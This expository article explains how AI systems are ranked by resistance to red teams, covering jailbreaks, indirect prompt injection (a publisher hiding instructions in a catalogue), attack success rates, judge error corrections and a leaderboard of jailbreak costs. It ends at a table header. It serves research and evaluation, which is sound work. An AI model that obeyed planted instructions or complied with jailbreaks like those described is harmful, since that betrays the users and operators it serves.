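# Ranking AI systems by their resistance to red teams

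## What a red-team ranking is

A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks an AI system to find out where it fails. A red-team ranking orders several systems by how well they withstand such attacks. The system that fails least often, or takes the most effort to break, comes first. The ranking covers the whole system, which includes the model (the trained program that writes the replies), its settings, and any filters around it, because an attacker has to get past all of them.

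Organisations used red teams long before anyone ranked AI systems with them. For most of that history, red teams were meant to show an organisation the weaknesses in its own plans, which doesn't require a score.

### From war games to league tables

In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later used the term more broadly. Its report *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) counts devil's advocates and independent advisory boards as red teams, along with teams that play the enemy, because they all challenge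 the organisation that set them up.

Computers gave red teams something they could actually break into. In the 1960s, time-sharing let several people use one machine from separate terminals, so one user's data sat in memory beside another's. RAND staff tried to get around these machines' controls for the government. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, a panel working for the US Air Force reported in 1972 that "tiger teams", as such attackers were then called, had succeeded whenever they tried. This was an important warning, but it gave no basis for ranking the systems because all of them had been broken into. A ranking requires some measure of how often or how easily each system is broken into.

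The security profession has since settled on a fairly narrow meaning. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as people whom an organisation authorises to imitate an adversary's attack, to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested red-teaming AI systems too, and asked what skills it takes to undermine them and how those skills are distributed.

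For AI the meaning is looser. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says many people think of an AI red team as a group of testers who try to make a model produce unwanted output. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find "flaws and vulnerabilities", a definition that doesn't specify which flaws, who should look for them or when they may stop. The government has since rescinded the order (*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, 2024). *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six early exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for success.

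In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one language model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew an offensive reply. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues published 38,961 attacks by 324 paid crowdworkers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The attacks targeted twelve Anthropic systems, covering four kinds of safety treatment at three model sizes each. Workers were assigned systems at random and did not know which one they were talking to, so the study already had the basis for a ranking. The systems that generated sixteen replies and showed only the two least harmful were the hardest to attack overall, though often because they were evasive.

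CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body within NIST. According to a CSET survey of testing tools, summary numbers that allow comparisons between models are now a main feature of most red-teaming reports.

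Majumdar and colleagues regard much of this as a loss. They think red teaming should question a project from its inception, including whether it needs AI at all, and that hunting for "gotcha" failures in a finished model comes too late for that. The objection is fair, but it limits what a ranking can cover more than it undermines ranking itself, since a ranking must put the same question to several systems and get answers that can be counted. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a position paper, makes a proposal that is easier to accommodate, that AI red teams also test the ordinary software around the model.

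### The vocabulary, in a library

Suppose a public library runs a chat assistant that answers readers' questions. The librarians have told it never to give away the ending of a detective novel, and they ask a red team to test whether it follows the rule.

An *attack goal* is one forbidden result, here the name of the murderer in one novel. An *attempt* is one attack sent to one system in pursuit of one goal. A *campaign* is a series of attempts in which each may build on the last, as when a tester keeps rewording a request after refusals. An attempt counts as a *break* when the judge decides that it reached its goal.

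The *judge* may be a librarian who reads the replies, a rule that searches them for the murderer's name, or another language model. The rule would wrongly record a break if the assistant answered "I can't say whether it was the gardener". People are less literal, but they disagree about which attacks succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations and found only poor to fair agreement. The CSET survey covered 18 tools that can run tests on a system directly. Over half included an AI model as judge, and the survey found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the verdicts were.

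A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a system to comply with a request it should refuse, as when a reader talks the assistant into revealing the ending. A *prompt injection* consists of hostile instructions that make a system depart from its task, and they need not come from the user. For example, if the assistant also reads publishers' catalogues to draw up reading lists, a publisher could hide a line in its catalogue telling any AI to put that publisher's novel first. A reader who asks for a list would then get a rigged one. This is an *indirect* prompt injection, because the instructions are in material that the system reads. The contest that CAISI describes tested indirect injections against agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with e-mail, websites or code. A planted line can do more damage in those tasks than in a reading list.

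The publisher and the nosy reader belong to different *threat models*. A threat model specifies who attacks, for what goals, and with what access and resources. The reader has a chat window and half an hour, while the publisher can plant text but never talks to the assistant. A system might rank first against the reader and last against the publisher. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires people to test its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the testers lockpicks, and if it fears con artists, it gives them personnel files. Giving them the wrong tools leaves the bank with a false sense of security. Organisers can deliberately vary the testers' access, which the Defense Science Board calls a possible "control variable".

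The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of goals, that ended in a break. The two shares can rank the same systems differently, so whoever publishes a ranking has to state which one it uses. The figures below are invented and use the share of attempts. Three library assistants each faced the same ten goals, with twenty attempts at each goal.

| System | Goals | Attempts | Breaks | ASR (share of attempts) | Rank |
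|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10 | 200 | 6 | 3% | 1 |
| Birch | 10 | 200 | 18 | 9% | 2 |
| Cedar | 10 | 200 | 44 | 22% | 3 |

Alder broke least often and ranks first. Cedar broke about seven times as often and ranks last.

### "Better than" and "good enough"

The table supports the relative claim that Alder resisted better than Birch in this test. It can't establish the absolute claim that Alder is safe enough, because that also depends on how many people will attack, how skilled they are and how much harm a break does. If a thousand readers a day attacked Alder and did as well as the testers, 3% would mean about thirty spoiled endings a day, which a library could tolerate. If the same 3% stood for leaked borrowing records, the library ought to switch Alder off, even though it would still be the best of the three.

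Absolute claims are also harder to support because red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. CSET advises reading red-team results as a snapshot taken under particular conditions. A relative claim requires less, since a judge who is too strict with all three assistants inflates every rate in the table but may leave their order unchanged. Being too strict with only one assistant can change the order. In the contest on 13 models, attackers broke every model at least once, so none could be called unbreakable, but the number of successful attacks still differed sharply from model to model.

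The kind of claim needed depends on the decision. A relative claim is very useful to a buyer who has already decided to use an agent and only has to pick one, and CAISI presents such comparisons partly as help for these users. It also found that resistance did not rise uniformly with capability, so a buyer cannot assume that the most capable model is the most resistant. Developers use relative claims to compare versions of their own product, for instance with and without a new filter. But deciding whether to release the product at all requires an absolute claim, because ranking first among weak rivals is a poor reason to release it.

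Government institutes compare products across companies. For example, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models. The institutes' priorities may differ from a developer's. CSET notes that companies may worry mainly about product safety, including false output and banned content, while national-security bodies may care mostly about society-wide harm. A ranking made for one purpose can mislead someone who uses it for the other.

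### The attacker is part of the instrument

The number of times a red team breaks a system depends on both the system and the attackers, and the count alone does not separate their effects. The attackers are part of the measurement, and they are hard to hold constant because they learn, differ in skill and change their methods.

Testers learn as they work, so the order of testing can affect a ranking. A tester who spends the morning on Alder and the afternoon on Birch can apply what they learned from Alder to Birch. If Birch then breaks more often, it may be the weaker system, or the tester may have improved.

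Skill varies widely even among people hired for the same job. Ganguli and colleagues found that some crowdworkers were particularly effective, and that about 50 of the roughly 300 produced about 80% of the attacks. Random assignment made it unlikely that the best attackers would be concentrated on one system, and the main results held after a correction for both prolific and unusually skilled workers. Without such precautions, a ranking of systems can reflect differences between the attackers instead. Working conditions also matter. Feffer and colleagues report that crowdworkers with little time tended to stay with topics where systems were easy to break, so harder topics could go untested.

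Method has the most striking effect. The 3.7% in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* came from a model that had no special training as an attacker. After the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever works, over 40% of its questions in one setting drew an offensive reply from the same chatbot. The rate rose because the attacker had found a trick that worked, not because the chatbot had become weaker, and 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". Ganguli and colleagues found that instructing a model to be helpful, honest and harmless made no discernible difference against live attackers, although it had looked effective in their earlier tests with a fixed set of prompts.

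Organisers can also distort the result by restricting the attacker or overruling the judge, and the Defense Science Board report describes a military example of each. Millennium Challenge 2002, a US exercise, was billed as giving the opposing commander some free play but became an orchestrated demonstration that allowed none. When the Japanese fleet rehearsed the battle of Midway in 1942, the presiding admiral set aside the umpires' rulings whenever they went against his own side.

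Holding the attacker constant makes a comparison fairer, but real attackers adapt, so the fairer test may be less informative about them. Test designs differ in how they balance fairness against realism.

A *fixed-opponent design* tests every system with the same attacks or the same attacking procedure. For the library, that could mean sending one stored list of 200 messages to Alder, Birch and Cedar. The test is easy to repeat, and no system faces an easier attacker than another. However, the list goes out of date, and the results depend on where it came from. According to CAISI, in the contest on 13 models, attacks that had worked on the sturdier models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. A list collected from weak systems could therefore make strong systems look more resistant than they are.

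An *escalating-challenge design* raises the pressure until the system fails or the attack budget (the limit on attempts, time or money) runs out. The testers might start with a plain request for the ending, then try fifty rewordings, and finally give an expert a day to try. Each assistant's score is the level at which it failed. An owner wants to know how much effort a break takes, and this score comes closer to measuring that. The design assumes that each higher step is harder for every system in the test, and it cannot rank the systems that survive to the end.

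An *open-ended red team* chooses its own methods, targets and stopping point. This design is the closest to the older practice, and it can find failures that nobody thought to list. For example, Anthropic staff who probed their models informally found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the crowdworkers' 38,961 attacks. Public contests keep some of this freedom but add rules. The freedom makes ranking difficult, because finding five breaks in Alder and two in Birch may mean only that the team had three weeks for Alder and four days for Birch.

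## Defining a successful attack and the number to rank by

Alder's ASR of 3% describes one test with 200 attempts, but the librarians want to know how often readers will get past Alder once it is in use. Statisticians call the quantity someone wants to know the *estimand* and a test score an *estimate* of it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to red teaming in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They argue that a ranking compares estimands and uses the scores only as evidence about them. If two scores estimate different things, the system with the lower score may not be the more resistant one.

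### What a score estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use a drug trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one. With enough patients, doctors can infer that the new treatment keeps more people alive. But if the researchers had counted survivors after two years in one group and after three years in the other, adding patients would not help, because the two percentages would measure different things. No reasonable medical study would do this, but red-teaming studies often do the equivalent because many different quantities are called attack success rate.

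The estimand is the probability that the attack succeeds on a goal drawn from a specified distribution. To define it, organisers have to set success criteria, which determine which replies count as breaks, and a rule for combining several attempts at the same goal. They also have to spell out the threat model by specifying how often attackers want each goal and the conditions of the attack, including whether attackers may practise on the system itself.

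Nobody can observe that probability directly, so testers use a judge as a proxy for the success criteria and a list of test requests as a proxy for the distribution of goals. Two scores are comparable if their estimands are comparable, which Chouldechova and colleagues call *conceptual coherence*, and each score is a valid measurement of its own estimand.

Running the same procedure on every system does not guarantee either condition. For example, one system may have seen the test requests during training. Valid tests also don't have to be identical. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different requests in English and French, but both versions should use the same definition.

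### Which replies and which goals count

Suppose a reader asks Alder for the murderer's name, and Alder names the wrong person. Alder tried to answer rather than refusing, but the ending is still secret. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on the criteria.

Published tests define a successful attack differently. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of eight models by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The researchers could not always reproduce the success rates that earlier papers had reported for the same attacks. One reason they give is that the field has no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some studies count any reply that isn't an explicit refusal, some require a substantive attempt to answer, and others require a reply that achieves the harmful purpose.

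The score at which a reply counts as harmful can greatly affect how resistant a system looks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) graded replies from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted scores of 3 or higher as harmful. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) also used a scale from 1 to 5 but set the threshold at 4. On both scales, a 3 means partial help, such as general information without usable instructions. A system that usually gives partial help would therefore look weak in the first study and strong in the second.

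Maple and colleagues handle half-answers by scoring each reply from 0 to 2 on two separate properties. *Legitimization* is how far the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable, and *enablement* is how much it helps someone carry the act out. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale counts as a break. A reply that condemns a crime but gives working instructions for it is therefore a break, and so is one that praises the crime without giving any help. Keeping both scores shows which kind of failure a system is prone to, which a single yes or no would hide.

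The goals can also be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks in 2024. Each request was meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Models complied with 31% to 52% of them at the first attempt without a jailbreak, and in some categories with 80% or more. But many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps and another about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. The high compliance rates therefore don't necessarily mean that the models were very unsafe.

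Chouldechova and colleagues compared all ten requests in the political activities category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that answering one request would clearly violate the policy, that seven requests were borderline and that two were clearly harmless. Several only asked whether the model *could* do something. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks succeeded most often in this category, at over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Because the test contained hardly any forbidden political requests, the systems' resistance to them remains unknown.

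Even when the violations counted are genuine, comparing their rates between categories of harm is risky because nobody calibrates the difficulty of the requests. A system may face easy requests about one kind of harm and hard ones about another. The comparison makes sense if the requests come from real use, since the rates then describe how often each kind of harm occurs.

### One attempt or many

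In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their new jailbreaking method with an established one on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The new method scored 0.89 and the established one 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues later examined the experimental setup and found that the two scores measured different things.

The old method spent 500 steps refining an addition to each request, and then the researchers judged one reply. The new method left the request unchanged and drew eight replies under each of 49 combinations of the settings that control how the model picks its words, for a total of 392 replies per request. A scoring model then selected the most promising of these for the judge. The score of 0.89 is therefore close to the share of goals with at least one success in 392 attempts, while 0.31 is the share that succeeded in a single attempt.

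A success rate over 392 attempts can be high even if each attempt is very unlikely to succeed. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 392, this comes to 0.98. The new method may still be better, but the two scores can't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging 392 of the 500 versions that the old method produced along the way, so that both methods get the same number of chances.

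The same arithmetic can reverse a ranking. In an invented example with 100 goals, each attempt against System A succeeds with probability 0.5 on 10 goals and never succeeds on the other 90. Each attempt against System B succeeds with probability 0.02 on every goal. The table gives the expected share of goals that an attacker reaches at least once.

| Attempts per goal | System A | System B | More resistant |
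|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | B |
| 5 | 9.7% | 9.6% | B |
| 6 | 9.8% | 11.4% | A |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | A |
| 100 | 10% | 87% | A |

The order flips between the fifth and sixth attempts. A is very weak on a small share of requests, and the attacker finds nearly all of those breaks within a few attempts. B is slightly weak on all requests, so every further attempt adds breaks. Both rankings are correct, but for different numbers of attempts. If a publisher reports only "ASR" without that number, readers can't tell which ranking they are seeing.

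Real models can move from A's pattern towards B's when someone changes a setting. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment of Huang and colleagues on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 0.2 for nearly all settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 attempts rose steeply with the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of words is. At higher temperatures, many easy requests succeeded less often, but more of the hopeless ones had a small chance of success. Much of the apparent effect of dangerous settings came from combining randomness with many attempts.

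They also tested what repetition alone could achieve by sending each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat up to 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a break. In the original comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best had scored 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and many of the others had stayed below 60%. The original study compared these scores with a baseline of 31%, which allowed only one attempt per request. Most of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage could therefore have come from the extra attempts.

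The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. The 83% also includes the harmless requests about dating apps and subscriptions, and the judge had 50 chances per request to make a mistake. That makes it a poor measure of how dangerous the model was, but it is still good evidence that the baseline needs to include repetition. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, so its success rates are now of historical interest, but the argument about counting applies to any system whose replies vary.

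Some reports replace the best-of-many count with the success rate of the single best attack, which is yet another estimand. Suppose three attacks each succeed on a different third of the goals. An attacker who may use all three reaches every goal, while the best single attack reaches a third of them. Researchers have used "Top-1" for both quantities. If they also pick the best attack using the same goals on which they report its score, the score will be too high, because part of the attack's lead was luck on those goals.

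### When the judge is wrong

Suppose two teams agree on the criteria, the goals and the number of attempts. Their scores can still mislead, because a judge makes mistakes. For tests with one attempt per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues describe the effect with this formula:

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the estimand, the true probability that an attack succeeds. E(ASR) is the expected score, the average over many repetitions of the test. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real breaks the judge recognises. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks the judge wrongly counts as breaks. The first term counts the real breaks the judge catches, and the second adds its false alarms.

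Now suppose two systems are equally weak, with α = 0.5 for both, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On the first system, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the expected score is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On the second, it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so the expected score is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The first system appears clearly more resistant, although the only difference is the kind of mistake the judge makes. Checking only the judge's accuracy would miss this problem, because the accuracy is the same for both systems.

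Researchers who tested Claude 2.1 in 2024 found that their judges often misclassified one of its ways of answering safely as a successful attack, which rarely happened with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put the success rate of one jailbreak at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%, reversing the order of the two models.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four automated judges over the same 596 replies, which three people had already labelled. The majority of human labellers rated about 45% of the replies as breaks. Gao's reported error rates imply an ASR of 53% for a classifier built for the task, and 36%, 8% and 3% for three general chat models given a short grading instruction. The chat models were all small, and Gao did not tune the instruction, so better prompting might have narrowed the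 gap. But a team that used one of these judges without checking it would have had no way of noticing the error in its ASR.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which replies it grades. The classifier in Gao's experiment comes from HarmBench, a widely used set of attack tests, and it agreed with the human majority on 90% of the replies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an earlier check on 300 items, in which HarmBench's classifier matched the reference labels on 78%. When Schwinn and colleagues tested it on replies to unmodified harmful requests, it was right about 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. Half of the replies in that comparison were harmful, so guessing would have done about as well.

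The last result comes from the largest audit so far, with 6,642 human labels. Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label only replies that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and people found about 22% of them harmful. This selection excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the audit measures how well judges classify difficult replies, not how often they err across a whole test. The difficult replies still matter because the first judge would have counted every one as a successful attack.

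People disagree as well, though less than they did in the study by Ganguli and colleagues. Three experts labelled the 200 items in the 300-item check that came from jailbreaks, and agreed on about 95% of them. The other 100 were harmless examples the researchers added separately. Many studies report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Annotators reached 0.73 in *ATTCK-R* (2026) and 0.69 in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025). When nine reviewers at MLCommons labelled the same 40 replies, their reliability was 0.88 on whether a reply was a break, but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. Evidently they could agree on a verdict but disagree on the reason. Only one person labelled each of the remaining replies, so disagreement over those can't be measured.

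Many judges tend to count too many breaks. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports that two judges agreed with human inspection in 94% and 98% of sampled cases, and every disagreement was a false alarm. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a judge agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies, and all five errors were false alarms. Despite this agreement, the judge reported a success rate of 32.3% for one model in a control condition where the raters found far fewer breaks.

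*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports the opposite tendency, with 26 missed breaks and 10 false alarms among 270 replies. The paper gives these as a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but it divides both counts by all 270 replies, while the formula needs false alarms as a share of harmless replies only. The published precision of 94.4% implies about 75 harmless replies, so the FPR was roughly 13%. The judge also missed about 13% of real breaks. Most replies in this sample were harmful, so the misses outnumbered the false alarms. With the same error rates, a judge would overstate the ASR of any system that truly breaks less than half the time.

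Using several judges seems an obvious remedy. Owiredu-Ashley tried it in a small pilot with 15 conversations, five each with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The same three models served as judges, and a conversation counted as a break if their median score was at least 4. Four conversations met that threshold, and all three judges agreed on each. They disagreed mostly over whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which doesn't affect the number of breaks.

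This is mildly encouraging, but there were only four breaks, and Owiredu-Ashley warns against treating any of the rates as a stable property of a model. The pilot also had no human labels, so it cannot show that the unanimous verdicts were right. Schwinn and colleagues' audit did have human labels, and on some goals its four judges were nearly unanimous but consistently contradicted them. A majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the judges share.

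### Correcting the score with human labels

If people label a sample of the replies, organisers can estimate the judge's TPR and FPR and solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The judge in *ATTCK-R* had an FPR of about 0.12 and missed about 15% of the violations, so its TPR was about 0.85. A reported ASR of 15% would then correspond to a true rate of (0.15 − 0.12) / 0.73, or about 4%, and a reported 60% to about 66%. The correction lowers low rates and raises high ones. The paper puts the error in its success rates at about 2.5 percentage points either way, but the formula gives an error that small only if the true rate is between roughly 35% and 54%. For a system with a true rate of zero, the expected error is about 12 points.

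Resistant systems are therefore the hardest to score, since most of the successful attacks the judge reports against them may be false alarms. For instance, two systems with true rates of 1% and 3% would have expected scores of about 12.7% and 14.2% with this judge. The second system breaks three times as often as the first, but their scores would be nearly the same.

Applying the same correction to every system does not change their order, because a higher score always gives a higher corrected rate as long as the judge's TPR exceeds its FPR. Correction can change the order only if the judge's error rates differ between systems, and checking this requires separate labels for each system. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance by system and by attack method. This takes more labelling than a single overall check, but the overall check does not help a ranking.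 The number of labels needed is a sample-size question that belongs with the checks on repeatability.

The labelled replies also have to resemble the replies in the test. Maple and colleagues measured their judge on 859 labelled replies and found that it flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones and missed 16.4% of the harmful ones. If those rates held throughout the benchmark, even a system that never gave a harmful reply would be expected to score 37.9%. Yet the measured rate across all systems was 11.08% without jailbreaks and 18.65% with them, and the most effective category of attacks reached only 35.7%. Putting 18.65% into the correction formula gives a true rate of minus 42%, which is impossible.

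The judge must therefore have raised far fewer false alarms in the benchmark than in the labelled sample. The sample probably contained a larger share of confusing replies, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. Maple and colleagues advise against treating their absolute rates as precise. They consider the judge stable enough for relative grades, but they concede that its errors may vary between systems. If the errors do vary, the grades have the same problem as the worked example with 0.46 and 0.60.

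Gao recommends a simpler correction: multiply the ASR by the judge's *precision*, the share of the breaks it reports that are real. This works well for the HarmBench classifier, whose 53% becomes 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. But it doesn't account for breaks the judge missed. The chat model that would have given an ASR of 8% had a precision of 0.94, so its corrected score would still be about 8%.

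False alarms do much more harm when an attack makes many attempts on each goal. A judge with an FPR of 1% will report at least one break in 392 failed attempts with a probability of 0.98, so nearly every goal will seem to have fallen even if the system is unbreakable. Schwinn and colleagues found this effect when they compared five attack methods on a small model, Gemma-3-1B. The method that tries the most variations had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after they multiplied the rates by precision. They recommend continuing the attack after the first reported break on a goal, because several reported breaks make it more likely that at least one is real.

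*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) turns this advice into a correction. If the judge reported *K* breaks on a goal and its precision is *p*, the goal counts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* of a success. At a precision of 0.3, a goal with one reported break counts as 0.30, and a goal with five counts as 0.83. The researchers estimated *p* from up to 100 labelled replies for each attack method. The correction assumes that the judge's errors are independent, which is doubtful if the system keeps giving similar replies to the same request. It also comes out slightly too low on average, because *p* is an estimate, and it ignores harmful replies that the judge missed. In one case the judge had flagged only 65 replies, so people read them all, and the ASR fell from 0.367 to 0.117.

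### Which number to rank by

Even with a perfect judge, organisers have to choose which measure to report. Systems A and B from the example above swap places in the ranking depending on that choice.

| Number | System A | System B | More resistant | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per attempt | 5% | 2% | B | Planning for many users who each try once |
| ASR at 10 | 10% | 18% | A | Protecting particular secrets from a persistent attacker |
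| Average attempts to first break, with a random goal each time | 20 | 50 | B | Making any break at all expensive |
| Distinct goals broken, with 100 attempts at each | 10 | 87 | A | Planning repairs |
| Severity-weighted harm | Depends on the goals | Depends on the goals | Depends on the weights | Choosing a system when some breaks do far more damage |

The rate per attempt predicts how many attacks will succeed, as in the estimate of thirty spoiled endings a day for Alder. An operator who expects casual mischief, with each break doing a little damage, should prefer B. The rate is less useful if a single leak is a disaster, because then the number of failed attempts before it hardly matters.

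ASR at *k* is the better measure when a persistent attacker wants one particular thing. The threat model should determine *k*. A service that suspends accounts after three suspicious messages might use *k* = 3, unless attackers can easily open new accounts. If nobody knows how persistent the attackers will be, it is best to publish the rate for several values of *k*, so that buyers can see whether the ranking changes and at what value.

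The number of attempts needed for a first break, or the cost of those attempts, measures the attacker's effort or expense. Both measures depend on what the attacker wants. Someone who will accept any break needs about 20 random attempts against A, but only two if they know which goals are vulnerable. Someone who wants one of A's other 90 goals will never succeed. Against B, either attacker needs about 50 attempts. Using cost puts attacks with very different prices per attempt on one scale.

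Timm, Struppek and colleagues ranked models this way for the research organisation FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). They searched for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that succeed on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five dangerous fields. Finding one by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could only give a lower bound on the cost for those two. Estimating such bounds is part of testing systems under increasing pressure until they fail. The dollar figures also depend on this team's toolkit, and an attacker who already has a working jailbreak pays almost nothing.

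Timm and colleagues also counted distinct universal jailbreaks. Of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, 63 worked on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations that experts put together, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. The order stayed the same, but Grok's count fell from three and a half times Gemini's to less than twice. The count depends on who chooses the combinations and on how different two attacks must be to count as distinct. Developers can use it to judge how much they have to repair, and a breakdown by field to see where. The experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other fields. The count matters less to a buyer, since an attacker needs only one jailbreak.

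Developers sometimes want to know how much attacks add to a system's ordinary failures. Maple and colleagues measure this with the *resilience gap*, the rate of safe replies without jailbreaks minus the rate with them. The gap should not be used to rank resistance, because a system that already fails on plain requests can have a small gap even if it resists attacks poorly. Three of their eight systems had a negative gap, meaning they gave more safe replies under attack. These systems may have detected the jailbreaks or failed to understand the rewritten requests.

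All of these numbers count every break as equally bad. Severity-weighted harm instead gives each break a weight for the damage it does and adds up the weights. Suppose two of Alder's six breaks leaked a reader's borrowing record, while all 18 of Birch's only gave away endings. If a leak is as bad as ten spoiled endings, Alder's total is 4 + 20 = 24 and Birch's is 18, so Birch ranks first. If a leak is only as bad as five, Alder's total is 14 and it stays first. Birch ranks first if the weight is above seven. No test can determine that weight, so the librarians should agree on it before they see the results and publish it with the ranking.

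## Testing every system against the same attacks

Once the librarians have chosen goals, a judge and a number to rank by, they need results for all three assistants. The most direct way to get them is the fixed-opponent design, which sends every assistant the same attacks.

### The procedure

For the library, a fixed-opponent test would go like this:

1. Choose the goals. The librarians pick 40 novels and write down what counts as revealing an ending.
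2. Collect or build the attacks. Testers write messages, gather published ones, or write a program that produces them.
3. Freeze the attacks, or the program, before any assistant in the ranking sees them.
4. Run everything under the same conditions, with the same number of attempts and the same limit on reply length, and preferably in the same week, since companies can change a hosted system at any time.
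5. Have one judge score all the replies without knowing which assistant wrote them, and check the judge's errors for each assistant separately.
6. Rank the assistants by the number chosen in advance.

The testers have to freeze the set of messages before they test any system. If they try the messages on Alder first and drop the ones that fail, only messages that work on Alder will remain, and Alder will look weaker than it is.

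If only Alder comes with a filter, the filter stays on, since the ranking covers whole systems.

The mix of attacks also affects the ranking. A list with 150 role-play messages and ten encoded ones mostly ranks systems by their resistance to role-play. MLCommons (2026) criticises ad hoc selection for a similar reason and starts from a taxonomy of attacks instead, so that testers can show which types they covered.

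### What stays fixed

A frozen list lets testers compare systems message by message, but anyone who has the list can prepare for the test.

Testers can freeze an attacking program instead. Suppose a program may send 50 messages per novel and rewords its request after each refusal. Alder and Birch will receive different messages, because the program reacts to their replies, but they face the same procedure with the same budget. Fifty messages may cost far more on one system than on another, so the unit of the budget matters. The testers also have to freeze every part of the program. If the program relies on a language model rented from a company, the company may withdraw that model, and then nobody can repeat the test.

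A third option is to freeze a catalogue of techniques and rules for combining them, then draw combinations at random. Because the draws are a random sample, the results estimate what share of the possible combinations works against each system, with a margin of error. A hand-picked list doesn't support such an estimate. FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard uses random draws plus a hand-picked set.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

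The catalogue that Timm and colleagues built for FAR.AI contains 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, and 44 modify it or follow it up. They can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. Every model in the ranking faced the same 1,000 random combinations and the same 500 put together by one experienced red-teamer.

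The goals were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In each field, half were technical requests that would be harmful no matter who asked, and half openly stated a harmful intention.

Trying every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the researchers used three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per field and kept it for that field if it worked on at least four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again requiring success on at least half. Finally, they tried the attacks that passed on all 72 requests and counted any that succeeded on at least 54, or three quarters, as a universal jailbreak. The first stage loses few good attacks, since an attack with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing it if each request is an independent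 trial.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Money spent per jailbreak found at random | Modelled cost of finding one, by field |
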